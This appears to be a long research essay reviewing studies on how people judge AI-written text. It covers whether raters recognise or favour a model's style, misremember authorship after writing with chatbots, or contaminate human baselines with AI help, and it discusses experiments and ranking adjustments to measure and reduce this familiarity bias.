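Joos and colleagues had 214 people rate LinkedIn posts, some original and some edited by an AI model, without labeling which were which. On a five-point scale, the edited posts scored 0.02 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.01 higher for transparency, and neither difference was significant. Participants usually did not identify the edited posts as AI-edited. The result suggests that AI editing does little harm on average when readers don't notice it, but it doesn't show what would happen if they did.

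### Readers who have to guess

Readers seldom get a reliable label, so they often judge for themselves who made a work. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which a blogger asked readers to judge whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, and then to name their favourite. Of the 9,152 readers who had judged their own favourite, 76.6% said a person had made it. Other readers said so about the same pictures 54.6% of the time.

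Chen and colleagues found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human each picture looked to people in general and how often each person answered "human". The figure was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites. Liking a picture was no guide to its true source, since AI had made 55.6% of the favourites and 52% of all the pictures in the test.

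People who disliked AI art also made this mistake. Of those with the lowest opinion of it, 37% picked an AI-made work as their favourite, believing a person had made it.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from Porter and Machery, who had people read five poems by human poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5. One group of 230 people, who were not told who wrote the poems, rated each poem and then said whether a person or an AI had written it. For each extra point on a seven-point quality scale, the chance that they called the poem human rose by 11.5 percentage points.

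Readers were more likely to call a poem human if they liked it. This misled them because they rated the AI poems higher, at 5.30 on average compared with 4.18 for the human poems. They called 61% of the AI poems human, but only 55% of the human poems. Based on the ratings alone, the gap would be about 13 percentage points instead of 6, so readers were apparently a little less likely to call an AI poem human than a human poem they liked equally. They may have noticed some real signs of AI, but these affected their guesses less than how much they liked the poems.

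### Why liking and belief go together

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, which could all be true at once.

#### Belief changes enjoyment

People may enjoy a work more because they think a person made it. Porter and Machery's data offer some support for this. They told two other groups of readers who the poems' supposed authors were. Readers who saw poets' names rated the poems 0.81 points higher than readers who were told an AI had written them. Among readers who had to guess the author, poems they believed were human-written scored 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI-written.

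The two figures are close but may have different causes. The human label named a known poet, so it may have added prestige as well as a belief in human authorship. The picture data also fit this explanation, since the link between liking and belief was strongest among people who disliked AI art, at 24.8 points, and fell to 16.6 among those who liked it most. However, people named their favourite picture after judging all the sources, so they may have chosen from the pictures they already believed were human.

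#### Enjoyment changes belief

People may take their own enjoyment as evidence that a person made the work. This would explain why the link remained among admirers of AI art, who have less reason to prefer human work. Some people gave this reason themselves. When their explanations mentioned qualities such as beauty, emotion or meaning, their verdict was "human" 80% of the time for pictures and 90% for poems. But only 1.7% of explanations for pictures and 8.5% for poems mentioned such qualities.

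Readers in Porter and Machery's experiment could have let a belief about a poem's source influence their rating, even though they rated each poem before judging its source. The consent page had told them that the study was about authorship, so they could have formed that belief while reading.

#### Something else affects both

A work may seem intentional or meaningful to someone, who then both likes it and thinks a person made it. These two judgements were linked just as strongly for AI-made favourites and among people who had seen none of the pictures before, so recognition of famous human works can't explain the link. A sense of intention could arise from either human-made or AI-made pictures, but the researchers didn't measure it.

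#### People want their answers to agree

People who are asked both how good a work is and who made it may adjust their second answer to fit their first. Someone who has just praised a poem may feel that "human" is the consistent answer, and someone who has just called a picture AI-made may feel that they shouldn't praise it. Changing the order of the questions can't rule this out, because it could happen in either order. An earlier study of 65 people randomised the order and found that it made no difference.

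#### An experiment that could separate them

The data can't show whether liking a work leads people to believe a human made it or the belief leads them to like it, because nobody changed how much people liked a work while keeping the work the same. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment based on discounting, in which some people learn that their pleasure has an unrelated cause. Learning this should weaken the link between liking and belief if people treat pleasure as evidence of a human maker, but should make little difference if the belief causes the pleasure.

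Studies of raters have the same problem. If contractors give low scores to answers that they say "sounded like AI", they may have recognised the style, or they may have called the answers AI-like because the answers were bad.

Familiarity may weaken the link, which was 18.0 points among people who regularly made or critiqued AI images and 7.4 points among the 63 who described AI art as their job or greatest passion. The second group is small and may differ from other people in many ways, but the result is a reason to test experienced raters separately.

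### What a blind test does not hide

Researchers often hide models' names so that reputation can't influence ratings, but raters can still see each answer's wording, layout and punctuation. The AI models that Desai and colleagues tested associated OpenAI's texts with curly quotation marks and Anthropic's with spaces around dashes. On a live site, raters may also notice how quickly each answer arrives. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's comparison site, lists response speed as a possible influence on votes. A rater who knows that a certain model is slow could also use speed to guess which model they are reading.

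Experiments with AI judges suggest that a model's name can matter less than the answer itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions and favoured those from their own model without seeing the models' names. When the researchers revealed the names, this bias fell by about 8%. Without the names, the judges must have been responding to something in the answers, such as style or ways of reasoning, but they could have favoured these features without recognising the answers as their own.

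People's choices can also depend heavily on which model wrote a text. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation*, analysed 1,625 human choices between descriptions of the emotions in a video, written by seven AI systems. A simple program could identify which system wrote a description from its words alone 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A rule that always picked the system with the better record, without using the video or either description, agreed with the human choice 66% of the time.

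The raters may have liked some systems' styles, or those systems may have described the videos more accurately. Length alone did not explain the differences, since the wordiest system won only 63% of the time. The study shows that a dataset can contain strong preferences between sources and that a reward model could learn them from the text alone, though it doesn't show that raters recognised any system.

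For raters who compare two AI answers, beliefs about a particular model probably matter more than beliefs about AI in general. A contractor might recognise the style of a model that has often invented facts and mark its answers down, or recognise the company's newest model and assume it is better. The label experiments with people compared AI with human authors, so they don't measure how large these effects are.

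### Can people tell one model from another?

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which people read unlabelled answers and name the model that wrote each one. Studies of AI detection test an easier task, since a reader can notice that a text is AI-made without knowing which model wrote it. Even some AI models are much worse at identifying the source than at detecting AI text. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about 93% accurate in judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, but it named the right developer for only 59% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

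Some informal evidence comes from the dispute over GPT-4o and GPT-5. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* describes a site where people chose between unlabelled answers from the two models. According to First AI Movers' *GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, the site's creator told both models to give short, unformatted answers because otherwise "it's too easy to see which one is which". This is one developer's impression, and the developer did not report testing it.

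Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% and GPT-5 in 43%. If the conversations were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, though Surge AI calls it a clear preference.

The evaluators' comments are more useful here than their votes because they show that the evaluators noticed differences between the models. They found that GPT-4o was more casual and used more emojis, and that GPT-5 often ended with a formulaic offer to do more. An evaluator who had read complaints that GPT-5 was stiff might have used these differences to guess which model was which, but Surge AI did not ask the evaluators to guess.

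Joos and colleagues' results also suggest that some models' styles are easier to recognise as AI. Participants identified 48.9% of posts edited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as AI-edited, compared with 37.2% of posts edited by Gemma 3, a much smaller model from Google. Yet they had rated Claude's posts 0.18 points more trustworthy on a five-point scale. A recognisable style therefore doesn't always lower ratings, perhaps because the features that make it recognisable also make the text clearer.

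This makes it plausible that experienced raters can identify some models, especially from long, formatted answers. Nobody has measured how often they do, or how much it changes their scores.

### How two effects can cancel out

Familiarity with a model's voice can raise a rating because the text is easier to read, but it can also lower the rating because the rater recognises the model and distrusts it. Suppose experienced contractors compare two equally good answers, and only answer A is in a voice they know. Ease of reading adds 0.3 to every contractor's score for A. Some contractors also recognise the model and consider it unreliable, which lowers their score for A by 0.6.

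Contractors who don't recognise the voice choose A 57% of the time, and those who do choose it 43% of the time. If half the contractors recognise it, A wins 50% of comparisons overall, the same rate as would be expected from newcomers, who are affected by neither ease nor recognition. Comparing only these averages would suggest that familiarity had no effect, although it had changed the choices of every experienced contractor.

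The average also depends on how many contractors recognise the voice.

| Share who recognise the voice | How often A wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 44% |

If more contractors learn to recognise the model's voice as a project goes on, their early preference for it will fade and then reverse. This change could be mistaken for boredom. The same contractors might also favour the voice in short answers and penalise it in long ones, because short answers give fewer clues to their source.

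The numbers are invented, and recognition could affect the score in other ways. A contractor who trusts the model would raise the score further after recognising it, and another might only discount how easy the text is to read.

Haverals and Martin's results show two opposing effects, although the ease that comes from familiarity was not necessarily one of them. Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from 50%. People slightly preferred the AI passages, but the labels cancelled out this preference, so the second figure alone would wrongly suggest that they had none.

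There is weaker evidence that recognition has this effect when texts are unlabeled. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated answers from therapists and AI models, and the study tested whether those who could tell them apart gave different ratings. One estimate of the difference was −0.22 points, with a standard error of 0.20. The paper presents this as a sign that recognition made little difference, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a penalty of 0.6 points or a small bonus.

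The LinkedIn experiment comes closest to showing that average ratings can hide opposite reactions to AI-edited text. AI editing made almost no difference to average ratings, but participants who said afterwards that they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the edited posts lower than the originals. Those who said they had not judged posts this way rated the edited ones slightly higher. The correlation was weak, at −0.18 for trustworthiness. Participants also answered this question just after a task about spotting AI, so some who disliked the edited posts for other reasons may have decided only then that the posts had sounded like AI.

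## Do people remember which words were the model's?

A week after writing with a chatbot, people often misremember which ideas were their own, especially when they reworded the chatbot's ideas. People who edit a model's draft also leave much of its style in place, even when they feel the result sounds like them. This matters because developers use human writing as a baseline, for example when they score a model's answers against reference answers written by people. If those people had help from a model, or have picked up its phrasing, the baseline may carry the model's style.

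### How people infer where a memory came from

Psychologists call this kind of inference source monitoring. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the leading account of it in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia article of the same name that memories aren't labeled with their source, so people infer it from features such as sights and sounds, time and place, emotions, and traces of the thinking they did. According to *Monitoring what is real*, memories of things people thought up tend to contain more traces of mental effort and less sensory detail than memories of things they saw or heard.

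People usually infer the source of a memory quickly, and check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when they are distracted or have little time, or when two sources are similar. If they can't remember the source, they may choose a plausible one. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics.

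Suppose a contractor writes one answer about collapsed loaves and edits a chatbot's answer to a similar question. Both tasks involve the same desk, screen and topic, so sensory detail and context give the contractor few clues about which words were the chatbot's. Remembering the mental effort of writing might help, but editing takes effort too.

### Claiming someone else's idea

The framework also explains unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in which people mistake a remembered idea for their own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had students take turns suggesting unusual uses for objects such as a brick. The students then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, imagined others, and did not see the rest again. A week later, they tried to list only the ideas they had originally suggested.

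On average, students wrongly claimed as their own 0.3 of the other people's ideas they had not seen again, 0.5 of those they had imagined and 1.4 of those they had improved. In a second experiment, with ideas for improving student life, the averages were 0.6, 0.7 and 1.6. It made no difference whether students had improved the ideas for their own use or for an older person's.

Perfect and Stark argue that improving an idea leaves much the same traces of mental effort as inventing one. In their earlier work, people who imagined ideas that someone else had improved did not claim more of them as their own, so the cause seems to be the work of improving an idea rather than the extra detail. When people improved ideas twice, plagiarism rose to as much as 13 times the usual level, and the effect persisted when people were paid to avoid plagiarizing.

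People also mistake their own ideas for someone else's. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) found that people included their own ideas when trying to recall a partner's more often than they included the partner's when trying to recall their own. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which this pattern reversed for ideas that people had improved. A contractor who only reads a model's answers might therefore credit the model with too much, while one who rewrites them might claim too much of the model's work as their own.

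In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. When they later tried to recall their own words, they gave some of the computer's as their own, as people do with human partners.

### Memory after writing with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with a modern chatbot. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of one to three keywords, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They worked alone for half of the ideas and half of the sentences and used GPT-4.1 mini for the rest, in all four combinations of who supplied the idea and who wrote the sentence. When participants used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting parts.

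About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table shows the estimated accuracy of these answers.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
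|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the differences between rows are more reliable than the values themselves. Participants' actual accuracy for sentences was 72.8% overall, lower than every figure in that column, perhaps because it includes sentences they had forgotten altogether.

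When participants had written a sentence about the AI's idea, they usually claimed the idea too. Forgetting whose idea it was may be only part of the reason. The test showed people their sentences without the original keywords, so someone who remembered writing a sentence could have assumed that the idea was also theirs. That assumption is right when both came from the same source and wrong when they didn't, which matches the table. The 79.3% for ideas in the last row may therefore reflect this assumption more than good memory.

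Zindulka and colleagues also tried to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When people guessed, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the AI.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had remembered an idea's source correctly. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about the source was 85 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written up the AI's idea, although in the second case they were usually wrong about its source. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, people were no more confident about the idea's source when they were right than when they were wrong.

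Most participants used AI at least several times a week, so inexperience with chatbots can't explain the errors. More than half said that features of the writing, such as tone or length, had helped them decide. Knowing a model's style might therefore help a contractor remember which sentences the model wrote. It would help less if the contractor had put the model's idea into their own words or had come to write like the model.

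Contractors often rewrite the AI's text, but the experiment did not let people do this. Perfect and Stark's results suggest that rewriting would make the source even harder to remember, but their students reworked ideas rather than prose.

### Does ease of processing affect memory for source?

A phrase that comes to mind easily might seem like one's own. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, tested how ease of processing relates to memory for source in general. In their first experiment, 48 students studied words in large or small type at the top or bottom of a screen. Later, each word gradually became visible, and students pressed a key as soon as they could read it, then said what size it had originally been and where it had appeared. They read words faster when they remembered at least one of these details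 correctly than when they got both wrong.

The link between faster reading and better memory was inconsistent in later experiments. In two, it held for memory of when a word had been shown but not where, and in the last two the evidence for it was very weak. Huang and Shanks measured how easily people read the words but didn't vary it, so paying close attention when first seeing a word could have caused both faster reading and better memory.

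The same paper describes other experiments in which ease did have an effect. In one by Kurilla, a hidden flash of a word just before the test made people more likely to say they had studied the word in the typeface shown at the test, whether or not they had. Ease can therefore change people's beliefs about a source without making them more accurate.

It is hard to predict how this would apply to a model's prose. A contractor might think a phrase that feels easy is their own, or that they read it in the model's answers. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that fluent AI text may give people the illusion that they wrote it, but their participants tended to credit the AI when they guessed who had written a sentence. Ease may matter more when people have trouble telling their own words from the model's.

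### Edited drafts keep the model's style

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to edit drafts they knew a model had written so that the text sounded like their own. Participants chose six writing tasks, such as wedding vows or apology letters, in which their personal style mattered to them. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, they supplied details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it.

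The researchers measured style with a program trained to recognise authors. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the participants' own writing and 0.41 further from the model's. But the edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to their editors'. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than their own editors' unaided writing.

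Participants, however, rated the edited drafts as just as true to their personal style as the texts they had written alone, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations and a margin of error of about 0.18. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the program's measurements.

People may have removed the features they noticed and missed the rest. Some deleted dashes or changed "cozy" to "comfortable", which would leave the order of the points and much of the sentence rhythm intact. The program may also have counted features that the participants didn't consider part of their style. It had only two unaided texts from each person for comparison, both written for different tasks from the edited ones. Baumler and colleagues note that this could have made the edited drafts seem less like their editors' writing than they were.

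Feeling that a text is in your style is different from feeling that you wrote it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people felt less ownership of professional texts when they wrote them with AI suggestions, by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Tailoring the suggestions to a sample of each person's earlier writing restored about 0.4 points and raised the share of AI text in the result by five percentage points. So an assistant that imitates a contractor's style could lead the contractor to keep more of its text while feeling more like the author.

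### How often do crowd workers use AI?

The best current figures come from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and matched the histories to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions. The rate did not detectably rise over the three years.

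Earlier estimates were often much higher. *A Penny for Your Prompts* ran a survey about drones on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and used clues such as pasted text to look for AI-written answers. It also cites an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues for a summarising task.

| Work | Platform | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of studies | Prolific | 1% of submissions |
| Survey with written answers | Prolific | Under 10% of people |
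| Survey with written answers | Mechanical Turk | Over 80% of people |
| Summarising text | Mechanical Turk | 33–46% of people |

These figures can all be roughly right, because the platforms and tasks differ so much. Most studies on Prolific may give workers little reason to open a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid submissions, so the rate for writing reference answers could be well above 1%. They also had no records from other chatbots, which most of these workers used too. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably rely on it more than other workers do.

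The top 5% of workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, but even they seem to have used ChatGPT in only about one submission in 18. Workers risked little by using it, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

### What this could do to human baselines

If some texts in a human baseline come from a model, people and models will look more alike than they are. Let f be the share of baseline texts that the model wrote. If those texts are typical of the model, then

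$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 42% of a model's answers and 2% of answers people write unaided, a true gap of 40 percentage points. If the model wrote 1% of the answers in the human baseline, the measured gap is nearly the same, at 39.6 points. If it wrote 40% of them, the measured gap falls to 24 points.

Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation with the same pattern, in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. But in another simulation they cite, 4.4% AI use inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

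Edited drafts would have a smaller effect per text, since editing removes some of the model's style. They could still matter if contractors start most of their reference answers from a model's draft. When developers score models by how closely their outputs match those answers, the model that wrote the drafts could have an advantage. This is an inference from Baumler and colleagues' results. They did not use the edited texts to evaluate any model.

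Preference labels could be affected too. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% included AI-supplied answers to subjective questions, such as opinions or evaluations. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better may record the chatbot's preference as a human one. If enough raters did this, AI judges would seem to agree with people more than they do. Sehgal and colleagues did not examine preference labels separately, so the size of this problem is unknown.

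Raters may also repeat a model's phrasing even when they write without AI. Perfect and Stark asked their students for 16 new ideas and told them not to repeat any from the week before. The students still repeated about three in the first experiment and two in the second. If wording works the same way, which these experiments didn't test, contractors who had spent months reading one model's output could write reference answers in its style without using it, and a search for pasted text would find nothing.

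## How can the bias be measured and reduced?

A randomised experiment could show whether reading one model's output for weeks changes which answers raters prefer. Companies could also look for this change in the labels they already collect if they kept better records of what each rater had read. Several remedies might reduce the bias, but researchers have mostly tested them on other problems, such as factual errors that raters miss or a lack of variety.

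### A randomised experiment

Suppose a company recruits raters who rarely use chatbots and randomly assigns each to one of two voices, X or Y. For four weeks, they compare pairs of answers in their assigned voice. Both groups read the same claims about the same topics. Everyone then judges the same new pairs, each with one answer in X and one in Y that have the same content. These pairs cover new topics, because a claim that raters have read before can seem truer in any voice.

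The company records how often raters choose the voice they are used to. If X is simply more popular, raters used to X will choose their familiar voice more often, and those used to Y will choose theirs less often by the same amount, so with groups of equal size the average stays at 50%. An average above 50% would mean that exposure made raters like a voice more, and one below 50% would mean that they had tired of it or come to distrust it.

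In some pairs, the company could put a factual error in one answer and ask raters which answer is correct. If raters miss more errors in answers written in the voice they are used to, familiarity affects their judgment of facts as well as their taste. After raters have finished judging the pairs, the company could ask them to guess which voice each answer is in. Those who recognise the voice may be correcting for it, and an average over all raters could hide this.

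#### Keeping the content the same

The hardest part is changing the voice without changing anything else. Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify the source of most answers after another model paraphrased them, so a light rewrite may leave too much of the old voice. A heavier one may change the meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies one such change, in how certain a claim sounds. Participants compared a human-written scientific finding with a language model's version and rated which stated the claim more confidently. An experimenter could run the same test on X and Y and discard pairs in which one version sounds more certain.

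Other people could check the style and the meaning separately. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), participants saw a sample of the target style and chose which of two rewrites matched it better. They then compared both rewrites with the original text to judge whether the meaning was preserved. Raters in the main experiment should not do these checks, because checking would make them familiar with both voices.

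#### How many labels it would take

The effect could be as small as the 52.4% preference for chatbot words that Juzek and Ward found. Let p be the true share of choices that favour the accustomed voice. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent labels needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

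The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For 52.4%, n is about 3,400 labels, or 1,700 from each group, but for 55% it is only about 780. The company would need about 6,800 labels from each group if it gave only one group any exposure and compared that group's 52.4% with newcomers' 50%, because the difference between the groups would be half as large.

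These figures hold only if every label is independent, but some raters will respond more strongly to exposure than others, so labels from the same rater tend to be correlated. If each rater gives m labels and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many labels. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Labels per rater | Needed if ρ is 0.01 | Needed if ρ is 0.05 |
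|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,100 labels from 203 raters | 6,600 labels from 332 raters |
| 100 | 6,800 labels from 68 raters | 20,300 labels from 203 raters |
| 500 | 20,400 labels from 41 raters | 88,300 labels from 177 raters |

More labels from the same people soon stop helping. With a correlation of 0.05, an experiment needs at least about 170 raters to reach 80% power, however many labels each rater gives. A workforce like Anthropic's early one, in which about 20 people produced most of the data, would be far too small.

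A large developer could build the experiment into work it already pays for. Lambert gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller data contract, and six weeks is long enough for the exposure. But half of the raters would spend those weeks rating text in a voice other than the model's usual one, and their labels would be less useful for training.

### Checks on ordinary labels

#### Anchor items

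Anchor items are pairs of answers that stay the same throughout a project. If raters choose the answer in the model's usual voice in 50% of anchor pairs in the first week and 55% in the sixth, changes in the answers can't explain the increase. But a rater who sees the same pair twice may remember their first choice or like the text more because they have seen it before. A company could avoid this by preparing several sets of anchors and giving them to raters in different orders, so that each person judges each pair only once.

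Anchors would detect only fairly large changes. If 100 raters each judged 20 pairs in the first week and 20 in the last, the margin of error on the change would be about three percentage points even if all the labels were independent.

#### Logs of what raters have read

Raters' choices on the anchors could also change because of new instructions or chatbots they use at home. To separate these causes, a company could record, for each label, how many answers from each model the rater had already read, when the rater joined and which instructions applied. If raters join at different times, the company can then compare how a newcomer and a rater in their sixth week judge the same anchor on the same day. Raters who stay for six weeks may differ from those who leave, so the company should also compare each person's early and late choices.

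#### Tests of consistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether a rater has a real preference before training on it. They describe four tests. A rater should give similar answers when the same item is repeated, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when the order of presentation changes, and when different items raise the same issue. Few preference datasets allow the first test, because raters seldom see the same output twice.

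Two datasets contain enough similar items for some of these tests. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, the same person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 20% of 683 pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one person rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

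When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. If the two groups were equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

This shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering may favour severe annotators as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models. They expect companies to object to the cost of repeating items, and suggest repeating only a small subset.

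Consistency tests are a poor way to find a familiarity bias. A contractor who always prefers the style they know would pass them all, and removing less consistent colleagues would give that contractor's labels more weight. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter with the same limit. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which can catch people who vote arbitrarily but not a preference that most voters share. Giving raters the same items again helps only if the company checks which way their choices shift as they read more.

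### Adjusting rankings for style

Public rankings can allow for style without changing how people vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method on Chatbot Arena by adding terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z_k is how much the two answers differ in style feature k, and γ_k is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A computer estimates every β and γ together from the votes, then ranks the models by β alone.

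LMSYS used four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For each one, the difference between the answers is divided by their sum and then put on a common scale:

$$z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{A,k} - f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k} + f_{B,k}}\right)$$

This makes the length comparison relative. Before the final scaling, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Length had a weight of 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer by this measure would win about 56% of otherwise even contests. The layout weights were all about 0.03 or less.

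#### How the rankings moved

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena later added the number of emojis and the answer's tone to the adjustment, using a Gemini model to sort tone into five levels from very negative to very positive. With these included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell, and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral tone, rose.

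Zilinskas and colleagues used a wider set of features on the French site, including vocabulary and sentence length. Their full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Adjusting for style narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest of ten models' ratings from 365 to 208 points. On the scale that such rankings usually use, this lowers the top model's expected win rate against the bottom one from 89% to 77%.

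#### Is style part of quality?

The main objection is that the adjustment may remove real differences in quality along with the effect of style. A longer answer may be more complete, and LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. If good models tend to write such explanations, the adjustment wrongly attributes some of their advantage to length.

If the adjustment mainly removed bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that these rankings measured ability better. In *RSI Arena*, human ratings correlated with progress on benchmarks at 0.73 without the adjustment and 0.72 with it. Benchmarks leave out much of what people want from an answer, so these results don't prove that the adjustment is wrong, but they give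 no reason to treat the adjusted ranking as the true one.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the style-adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. Arena already does this for text, vision, search and documents. In August 2025, it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search because style seemed to affect votes differently there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

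#### A term for what the voter has read

Style terms are the same for every voter, so they can't distinguish a popular style from a familiar one. The formula would also need a term that depends on what each voter has read. Arena has added a similar term. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so the term adjusts for that advantage.

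This may be the closest thing to a familiarity effect in ordinary preference data, but there are other explanations. A model from the same developer may continue the conversation more smoothly. Starting a new topic before the contest would weaken this explanation. Users who chose that developer's model for their chat may also have liked its style from the start, which randomly assigning the first model would rule out. The changelog doesn't give the size of the advantage.

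Arena could also compare its new and regular voters. According to its *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names immediately after each vote. Regular voters could therefore learn to recognize models by their style, even though the models are anonymous during voting.

### Changing how raters work

#### Separate scores for correctness and style

Raters can score correctness separately from how much they like an answer, as they did for HelpSteer. Separate questions make the task clearer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that different annotators may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical.

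*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) asked people which of two texts answered the prompt better and, separately, which was closer to a given writing style. Raters agreed more about content (0.78) than about style (0.64), so a separate content score could give developers more consistent ratings than a single score that mixes content and style.

Raters can score style and correctness separately, but the scores may not be independent, because a familiar voice may also make an answer seem more correct. Each extra question takes time, and the developer still has to decide how much weight to give style.

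#### Instructions to check accuracy

In Bell and colleagues' experiment, judging accuracy protected people from the effect of repetition, but a general reminder to judge accuracy may do little for answers that raters haven't seen before. Requiring raters to open each link or look up one claim would probably help more, because it gives them evidence that doesn't depend on how the answer reads. It would make every label slower and more expensive to produce. A company could measure the benefit by planting errors in some answers and requiring a random half of its raters to do these checks.

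#### Rotating and mixing raters

Regularly replacing raters would reduce the share of labels from people who know the model's style well. But if liking grows with the logarithm of exposure, as belief did in Hassan and Barber's experiments, developers would have to replace raters very often, because a rater who has read 100 answers would already show more than half the effect of one who has read 5,000. New raters also make more mistakes. Lambert notes that the first weeks of a contract are partly for calibration, and that developers expect to throw out more of the early data.

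A company could instead keep its raters and have them read an even mix of text from several models. Familiarity should then give no model's style much of an advantage. The drawback is again that more of the labels would be on text unlike the output of the developer's own model. Rotation and mixing both follow from the psychology of repetition, but there is no direct evidence that either reduces this bias.

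#### Expert raters

Experts can catch errors that others miss. Wu and Aji's better-educated raters preferred the short, correct answers that crowd workers marked down. But an expert who rates one model all day can still get used to its style, just as anyone else can. Experts are also expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers at least $7.50 a comparison, and at that rate 3,400 labels would cost at least $25,500. Experts are probably most useful where answers contain facts that can be checked.

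#### Rewriting answers in a common style

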